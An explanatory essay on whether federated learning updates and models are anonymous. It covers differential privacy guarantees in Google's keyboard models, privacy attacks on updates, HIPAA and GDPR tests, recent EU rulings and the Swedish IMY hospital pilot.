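*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest system, in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates, and secure hardware on Google's servers does the training. The hardware can decrypt the data only for programs listed in a public log, so outsiders can check how those programs add noise.

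| Where the noise is added | What the server's operator can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On each client, in full | A noisy update from each client | Much more noise in total |
| On each client, in shares, with secure aggregation | A noisy sum | Fake clients that add no noise |
| On a trusted server | Every exact update | All attacks on single updates still work |
| On a trusted server, after secure aggregation | The exact sum | Attacks on sums still work |
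| In secure hardware | Encrypted uploads, which ones each round uses, and noisy results | Flaws in the hardware |

McMahan and Ramage's 2017 assurance that all the training data remain on the device does not apply to this new system. Privacy now depends on the hardware, the encryption and the noise. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known security limitations. The new system is still stronger than a server that can read every update, because outsiders can check most of the system.

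Google made a similar change in how its keyboard discovers new words. InfoQ (2025) reports that phones used to add all the noise themselves, and that the new method uses secure hardware.

### Adding up rounds and models

Each additional release from the same data weakens the privacy guarantee. In the simplest calculation, the epsilons and deltas of separate releases add up, so 100 rounds at ε = 0.1 give ε = 10. More careful accounting gives a lower total. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) reports an epsilon of 0.1094 after one round and 0.3566 after ten in a federation of three clients with bank data. The ten-round figure is about a third of what simple addition would give.

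An epsilon for one round is therefore a poor guide to the protection at the end of training. Xu and colleagues give figures for the whole run, which also cover the intermediate models sent to phones. They leave out the privacy loss from tuning the system and from training other models on the same phones.

Google often reports ρ, a measure from a related definition called zero-concentrated differential privacy. A smaller ρ means more privacy, and ρ can be converted to ε for a chosen δ. Values from separate runs add up. Google's German model for predicting the next word had a ρ of 0.48, and its German model for ranking possible words had a ρ of 0.89, so the total for a phone that helped train both is 1.37.

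### Google's keyboard models

In 2022 Google announced what it believed was the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a formal guarantee. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than 30 keyboard language models with such guarantees by February 2024. The table below lists some of the published results, with δ = 10^−10. The last column applies the earlier calculation and ignores δ.

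| Model and year reported | Phones per round | ε for the whole run | A 1 in 1,000 chance can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish in Spain, 2022 | 6,500 | 8.9 | 88% |
| Portuguese in Portugal, 2023 | 6,500 | 13.69 | 99.9% |
| Spanish in Spain, 2023 | 6,500 | 5.37 | 18% |
| Portuguese in Brazil, 2024 | over 12,000 | 0.994 | 0.27% |
| English, 2026 | 6,500 | about 4.7 (converted from ρ = 0.215) | 10% |

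The number of available phones explains much of the difference between Portugal and Brazil. Google estimated that Portugal had 830,000, enough for about 128 rounds before some phones had to take part again. Over 530 rounds, a phone could take part up to eight times. Brazil had about 16.6 million, so Google could use more phones per round and still limit each phone to two rounds out of 2,000.

Xu and Zhang describe a guarantee of ε = 10 as reasonable and ε = 1 as strong. But ε = 10 allows an attacker's confidence that a particular person's data was used to rise from 0.1% to 96%, so it's hard to call the updates anonymous based on the formal guarantee alone.

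These models lost little accuracy to the noise. When Google replaced its US English model, which lacked differential privacy, with one that had it, people picked the new model's suggestions 0.39% less often, while its predictions were 0.11% more accurate. Both models learned from millions of phones, but the private one had first trained on public web pages.

The 2026 English model has a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model. Daly and colleagues compared the two models with 3.5 million devices in each group and found no meaningful difference in typing speed or in how often people changed the suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

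Much of the improvement came from scheduling. The old system had to use whichever phones were charging and on WiFi, so some took part far more often than others. The new one collects the data first and then spreads it evenly over the rounds. With 11.8 million uploads, no device had to take part more than three times in 5,000 rounds, compared with eight times under the old system. To reach ρ = 0.232, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, and the old one would have needed 9.54.

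### What audits find

Epsilon sets an upper limit on leakage, whereas an audit measures how much a particular attack can extract. Hartmann and Kairouz audited Smart Text Selection with Secret Sharer. In this method, researchers plant unusual phrases, called canaries, in the training data and check whether the trained model assigns them a higher probability than similar phrases that were not in the data.

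The formal guarantee for these models was very weak, with an epsilon "in the hundreds". Yet even a little noise more than doubled the canaries' rank, so the model had memorised them much less. Xu and Zhang also say recent audits suggest that models may be more private than their worst-case guarantees imply.

This is a good reason to add noise even when a small epsilon isn't achievable. But the canary test detects memorised phrases in a finished model, so it can't show whether a server could match updates to people. An attacker with better auxiliary information might also succeed where the audit failed.

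The American standards agency NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody can be re-identified if customers use its software. The agency's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) explains how to judge such claims. A buyer should at least ask what epsilon and delta are, whose data and how many rounds they cover, and who can see the data before noise is added.

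### Why small federations pay more

Suppose five hospitals want a guarantee for each hospital and use Google's noise multiplier of 7. After averaging, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 7C/5, or 1.4C. The whole average update can't be longer than C, so the standard deviation of the noise in a single weight is larger than the entire update. With 6,500 phones, that standard deviation is only about 0.001C. The hospitals also take part in every round, so they would need even more noise for the same epsilon.

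A guarantee for each patient is more practical. The hospitals can clip each patient's contribution separately, so the noise only has to hide one patient among perhaps 100,000. This could work well for common diseases, but for a cancer with 40 patients across five centers, the noise may leave too little signal to learn from.

*A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) chose an epsilon of about 13.4 because values below 1 typically made such models no better than guessing. The paper argues that the higher value is acceptable when the aim is to stop a server from reconstructing exact records. That may be true, but an epsilon of 13.4 gives almost no formal protection against membership inference, because it allows an attacker's confidence that a person's record was in the training data to rise from 1 in 1,000 to 99.8%.

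The loss of accuracy may also be uneven. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) found that in a federated model for predicting hypertension, the noise at low epsilon harmed predictions more for people without the condition than for those with it.

### Compression and pruning

Because noise makes the model less accurate, some designers hope that other changes to the updates will protect people. Clients often compress updates already to save bandwidth. They may round each entry to a few bits, send only the largest entries, or send only each entry's sign. All of these methods discard information, and early experiments suggested that they stopped gradient inversion.

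Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* with a stronger attack by an honest-but-curious server. Their program searches for a version with a quarter of the full image's width and height, which leaves far fewer unknowns. A second network, trained on public photographs, then sharpens the result.

Each client trained on 16 photographs for five passes. The attack recovered recognisable pictures when each client rounded every entry of its update to three bits, and when it sent only the largest 5% of entries. Even when clients sent only the signs of the entries, the main objects and background shapes were visible. This makes sense because a compressed update still has to contain enough information about the data to train the model.

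The attack also worked against two purpose-built defences. Soteria prunes the internal representation of the data at one layer (80% of it in this test), and PRECODE inserts a layer that adds randomness. Both had looked effective against the older attack by Geiping and colleagues, so a defence that stops one attack may not stop a later one.

The attacker in these experiments knew the correct labels, and the networks had none of the normalisation layers that can make a model harder to attack. The results are strong evidence against relying on compression or pruning, but they don't show that every compressed update leaks its images.

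Yue and colleagues also tested clipping each training example's gradient and adding noise to it. With noise as strong as the gradient itself, most of the structure of the images survived. With noise 100 times as strong, some outlines remained, but the shared model was much less accurate. The researchers list epsilons from 1 to 108 for their noise levels, but the order pairs the most noise with the largest epsilon, presumably by mistake.

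This shows that adding some noise isn't enough, and that designers need to calculate the guarantee for what the server receives. It doesn't refute differential privacy, because noise that is strong in total can be weak in any one direction when spread over all the weights, and the second network can also supply details that photographs usually have.

### Training on k-anonymous records

Hospitals can also blur their records before training. Choudhury, Gkoulalas-Divanis and colleagues (2020), in *Anonymizing Data for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, adapted k-anonymity for this purpose:

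1. Each hospital makes its patients' basic details k-anonymous and merges some diagnoses into wider categories.
2. It trains on the blurred records and sends its updates as usual.
3. It also sends the server a list of the blurred combinations of values, so that users of the finished model can blur new patients' records in the same way.

The researchers simulated ten hospitals using the records of 921,167 patients who had taken certain painkillers and, in a separate simulation, 21,139 intensive care stays. Models with k between 3 and 50 predicted drug reactions and deaths better than models with differential privacy at epsilons between 0.01 and 0.9.

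The comparison favours k-anonymity because these epsilons are much stricter than those Google uses for most of its keyboard models. Also, no value of k corresponds to a particular epsilon. Blurring has an advantage over noise, because someone who perfectly recovers a training record gets only a blurred one.

But this method again depends on a guess about what an attacker already knows. The researchers set it to protect against someone who knows a patient's basic details and up to two other facts, such as diagnoses, but a relative or a newspaper reader may know three. A patient treated at two hospitals may also have two differently blurred records, which an attacker could compare, as in Sweeney's example of repeated releases. Choudhury and colleagues measured the models' accuracy but did not try to attack them.

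## When the law treats updates as anonymous

Data protection law mostly stops applying once data are anonymous. The duties in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, cover personal data but not anonymous data. An organisation using personal data must have a legal basis for doing so, tell people what it does with their data, deal with their objections and report serious breaches.

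Removing names is not enough to make data anonymous. If codes have replaced the names and someone could restore them with a separately kept key, the data are pseudonymous and remain personal data, at least for whoever has the key. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, sets a lower standard. It exempts data that a hospital has de-identified in one of two ways, even if a small risk remains that someone could identify a patient.

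In both systems, the law still covers a hospital's training on its patients' records. It is harder to determine how the law treats what leaves the hospital, which may be a single update, a sum of updates or the finished model.

### HIPAA's list of identifiers

The first route under HIPAA is to remove 18 kinds of identifier. They include names, medical record numbers, internet addresses, full-face photographs, all dates more precise than a year and nearly all places smaller than a state. The hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining data to identify a patient. The list rules out two of the three fields Sweeney used to find Governor Weld, his full birth date and his five-digit ZIP code.

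On a literal reading, an update passes easily, because it consists of weight changes and has no field for a name or a date. But if a model trains on full postcodes, an attacker may be able to recover one from an update by dividing one number by another, and it would then be odd to say that the hospital had removed that identifier. The list of identifiers also ends with a catch-all for any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code, which might cover a very distinctive update. The same doubts apply to a sum of updates or a finished model if someone can extract a listed identifier from it.

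A hospital can avoid these doubts by removing the listed identifiers from its records before training. Even a perfect attack on the update would then recover only records that already meet the standard. The update could still fail a linkage test, because Yoo and colleagues matched some patients in news stories to records with those identifiers removed.

The condition about actual knowledge adds little protection. According to the US health department's guidance, a hospital does not have actual knowledge merely because its staff have read studies showing that re-identification is possible. They could know all the research on gradient inversion and still use this route.

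HIPAA also covers only health care providers, insurers, companies that process their claims, and contractors who handle patient data for them. It doesn't apply to a company that trains a model for a phone keyboard.

### What an expert would have to measure

The second route is closer to a linkage test. A person with suitable statistical expertise must determine that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results. The department's guidance gives no number for "very small".

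For a federation, the expert would need to do at least the following:

1. Establish what each recipient sees, and over how many rounds. The server may see single updates or only sums, while the other hospitals see the shared model.
2. Attack the actual model with the strongest known methods, using the real batch size and number of training steps, and count how many records come back and how accurately.
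3. Try to link the recovered records to named people, using whatever a recipient could find, including news stories.
4. Test membership inference, both for people picked at random and for people whom a recipient already suspects of being in the data.
5. Repeat the tests when the model or the training procedure changes.

The expert should also report the risk to the most exposed patients. Suppose an attack identifies ten of 100,000 patients. The average risk is one in 10,000, but if those ten are the only patients with a certain rare tumour, the risk for anyone with that tumour is 100%.

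Differential privacy would make the expert's work easier, as long as a small epsilon covers all of a patient's records and everything the recipient sees.

### The European test

Under the GDPR, data are anonymous if nobody can be identified from them by means "reasonably likely to be used", whether by the organisation responsible for the data or by another person. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on its cost, the time it takes and the technology available. European regulators issued guidance in 2014 that lists three risks to check. Singling out means isolating one person's data. Linking means connecting two records about the same person. Inference means deducing something about a person with significant probability. If any of the three is possible, the data may still be anonymous, but someone has to examine the risk of identification thoroughly.

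All three risks can arise in federated learning:

| Risk | Single update | Sum of many updates | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singling out | A phone's update usually comes from one person. A hospital's may reveal one patient's record. | Possible if only one person affects certain weights | Possible if the model has memorised a record |
| Linking | Attackers have matched updates to known people and to each other. | Difficult in large random groups, easier in small ones that meet repeatedly | Usually requires extracting a record first |
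| Inference | Can reveal words typed, traits or places visited | Can reveal that someone in the group typed a word | Can reveal that a person's data were used |

A phone's update is therefore hard to call anonymous when the company that receives it also has the owner's photographs or posts. A sum of updates from thousands of randomly chosen phones, with enough noise added, is much easier to call anonymous. The finished model has to be assessed separately.

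The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, considered finished models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish authority had requested. The Board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. It wrote that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, and that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. An update is therefore not anonymous in law just because it looks like meaningless numbers.

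The Board considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it directly and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant. This must hold "for any data subject", so a low average risk isn't enough.

The Board wrote about models, but its reasoning also fits updates. Its definition of a model includes those that will be trained further, such as the shared weights a server sends out each round. A client that returns its new weights, or the equivalent difference from the old ones, is in effect sending a model trained only on its own data.

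An organisation that claims its model is anonymous has to document why. The EDPB suggests regulators look at measures such as differential privacy, the amount of training data relative to the number of weights, and who tested the model and how. It warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. If the documents don't support the claim, a regulator may find that the organisation has broken the GDPR's accountability rule. Regulators may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one.

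The most direct guidance on updates is a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, and the Spanish privacy authority. In *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, Goldstein, Peñalba and de Salvador Carrasco (2025) warn against assuming that either the updates or the finished models are anonymous. They advise organisations to assess both case by case, starting when they design the system. They also see benefits in federated learning, because less personal data moves around and a single breach is very unlikely to expose everyone's records.

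Goldstein and colleagues write that reconstructing training data from updates is complicated, works for only a fraction of the data, and may not be possible in most cases. They ask whether someone could extract information about an individual from the updates to decide whether the updates are personal data. This test suits hospitals better than phones, because an attacker may be able to work out who sent a phone's update without reconstructing anything. Their paper is also not binding, and they state in it that it is not an EDPS policy position.

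### Personal for one holder and not for another

A hospital can repeat the calculation that produced its update because it still has the patients' records. The company running the server may have no realistic way to link the update to anyone. In September 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in EDPS v SRB on whether data can be personal for one holder and not for another.

The case concerned the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their data. The EDPS agreed with them. A lower court annulled his decision, but the Court of Justice set aside that court's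 ruling and sent the case back to it.

According to the CJEU's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), pseudonymous data are not personal data in all cases and for every person. Depending on the circumstances, removing the names may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the SRB still had to tell people about the transfer, whether or not Deloitte could identify who wrote the comments, because the court judged that duty from the SRB's point of view at the time it collected them.

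The court was applying the privacy rules for EU institutions. *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the judgment also guides how the GDPR is interpreted, since the GDPR defines personal data in the same words. The journal case note *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB* describes the court's approach to personal data as "relative".

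For federated learning, this probably means that a hospital isn't excused from telling patients about its updates just because the server can't identify them. The server operator's duties depend on what else it knows. A university that receives only sums from many hospitals, and has no other data about their patients, is in a position like Deloitte's. A company that trains a keyboard and also stores its users' photographs has much more data to link to the updates. These differences between operators matter less when a model is released to the public, because anyone with useful auxiliary information can download it.

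### A proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws, intended to cut costs for business. The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation that can't itself identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could.

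The last part matters most for federated learning. A server might be unable to identify anyone from a model it passes on to hospitals, while one of those hospitals could recognise a patient. Under the Commission's wording, the hospital's ability to do so would not by itself make the model personal data for the server.

The governments of the member states have taken a different view. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced it the same day. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they would keep the GDPR's existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy.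 Until the Council and Parliament agree on a text and it takes effect, the existing definition and the court's reading of it apply.

### The Swedish hospitals

The Swedish privacy authority, IMY, has examined these questions in a specific federation. Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital worked with AI Sweden, the national center for applied AI, to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. IMY advised them in a series of workshops in the autumn of 2022, its first pilot of this kind of guidance. It published its conclusions in *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023).

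Each provider was to train a copy of the model on details such as patients' sex, age and length of stay. A central server would combine the two sets of weights and send the result back for another round. The providers tested the set-up without real patient data.

IMY found that each provider probably had a legal basis for training on its own records. Swedish law lets providers use patient data to improve the quality of care, and IMY thought this could include developing an AI tool. The harder question was whether combining the weights disclosed one provider's patient data to the other.

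IMY relied on two attacks, both by one of the providers against the other. The first was membership inference:

1. The attacking provider gives the shared model the details of its own patients, which were in the training data, and those of invented patients, which were not.
2. It trains a second model to tell the two groups apart by the shared model's predictions.
3. It uses the second model to test other plausible combinations of details.
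4. It removes its own patients from the combinations that pass. The rest probably belong to the other provider's patients.

This works only if the two providers have similar patients. A correct match would reveal a diagnosis, because everyone in the training data had heart failure.

The second attack was model inversion. The attacker starts with a random patient and keeps changing the details until the model predicts readmission with near certainty. IMY describes the result as probably a real training record. This argument is weak because an invented patient who is very old and very ill could get just as high a readmission score. The search would also miss most patients who were not readmitted, because a good model gives them low scores.

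The providers estimated that either attack would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work, and might not succeed. IMY's report gives no success rate for either attack and doesn't explain how the attacker would get from a set of details to a name, though two neighbouring providers probably share some patients and could recognise them.

IMY concluded that it could not rule out that the providers would gain access to each other's personal data. "Cannot rule out" is a stricter standard than the "insignificant" likelihood that the EDPB adopted the following year. IMY said that its finding applied only to this federated learning set-up.

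IMY could have made a stronger argument. With only two participants, each can subtract its own weights from the combined result to get the other's, even under secure aggregation, and then attack that update directly.

### What happened to the project

After finding a possible disclosure, IMY asked whether the law allowed it. Both providers are public authorities, which may give each other information on request unless it is secret. Patient data are generally secret, and IMY did not assess whether an exception could apply. It did not prohibit anything, but the providers were left without a clear legal basis for exchanging weights.

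Valadi and colleagues write that the project was not extended as a result, despite its clear potential to improve care. One of them works at AI Sweden, which took part in the pilot. They cite the case as an example of concern about gradient inversion, but the two attacks IMY was concerned about use the finished model and the attacker's own data. Evidence that gradient inversion fails on modern image models therefore doesn't address IMY's concern about a model trained on tabular data.

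They also report that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, and now tend to treat it as a responsible way to share data after a proper risk assessment. They cite a 2026 government inquiry into privacy technology in public administration. The inquiry is evidence that official thinking has changed, but not that IMY has revised its assessment.

Other Swedish researchers, Brännvall, Linge and Östman, responded to IMY's report in *Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning* by testing how differential privacy and homomorphic encryption affect the usefulness of simple models. Homomorphic encryption lets a server combine weights without decrypting them, which would protect the providers from the server. But IMY was worried about the providers themselves, who must be able to use the finished model. Differential privacy addresses that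 risk more directly, and IMY listed it among the options worth exploring.

### Two kinds of mistake

Regulators can wrongly treat updates as anonymous or wrongly treat them as personal data. In the first case, patients lose their legal protection without knowing it, because nobody has to tell them about the transfer. If a better attack appears later, nobody may be keeping track of who has copies of the updates.

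If regulators are too cautious, patients lose the benefits of the research. A hospital with few heart failure patients may be unable to train a useful model alone, and pooling everyone's records in one place would usually expose more data. Valadi and colleagues are right that an attack that works only under artificial conditions is a poor reason to abandon a medical project.

But a project can go ahead even if its updates are personal data. The GDPR allows hospitals to use personal data, including health data, if they have a legal basis and suitable safeguards. The obstacle in Sweden was the lack of a clear rule allowing two providers to exchange weights that might reveal secret patient data. Lawmakers could write one with conditions such as a minimum number of participants, noise with a stated epsilon and a ban on re-identification attempts. The hospitals could then train their model without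 having to claim that the updates were anonymous.
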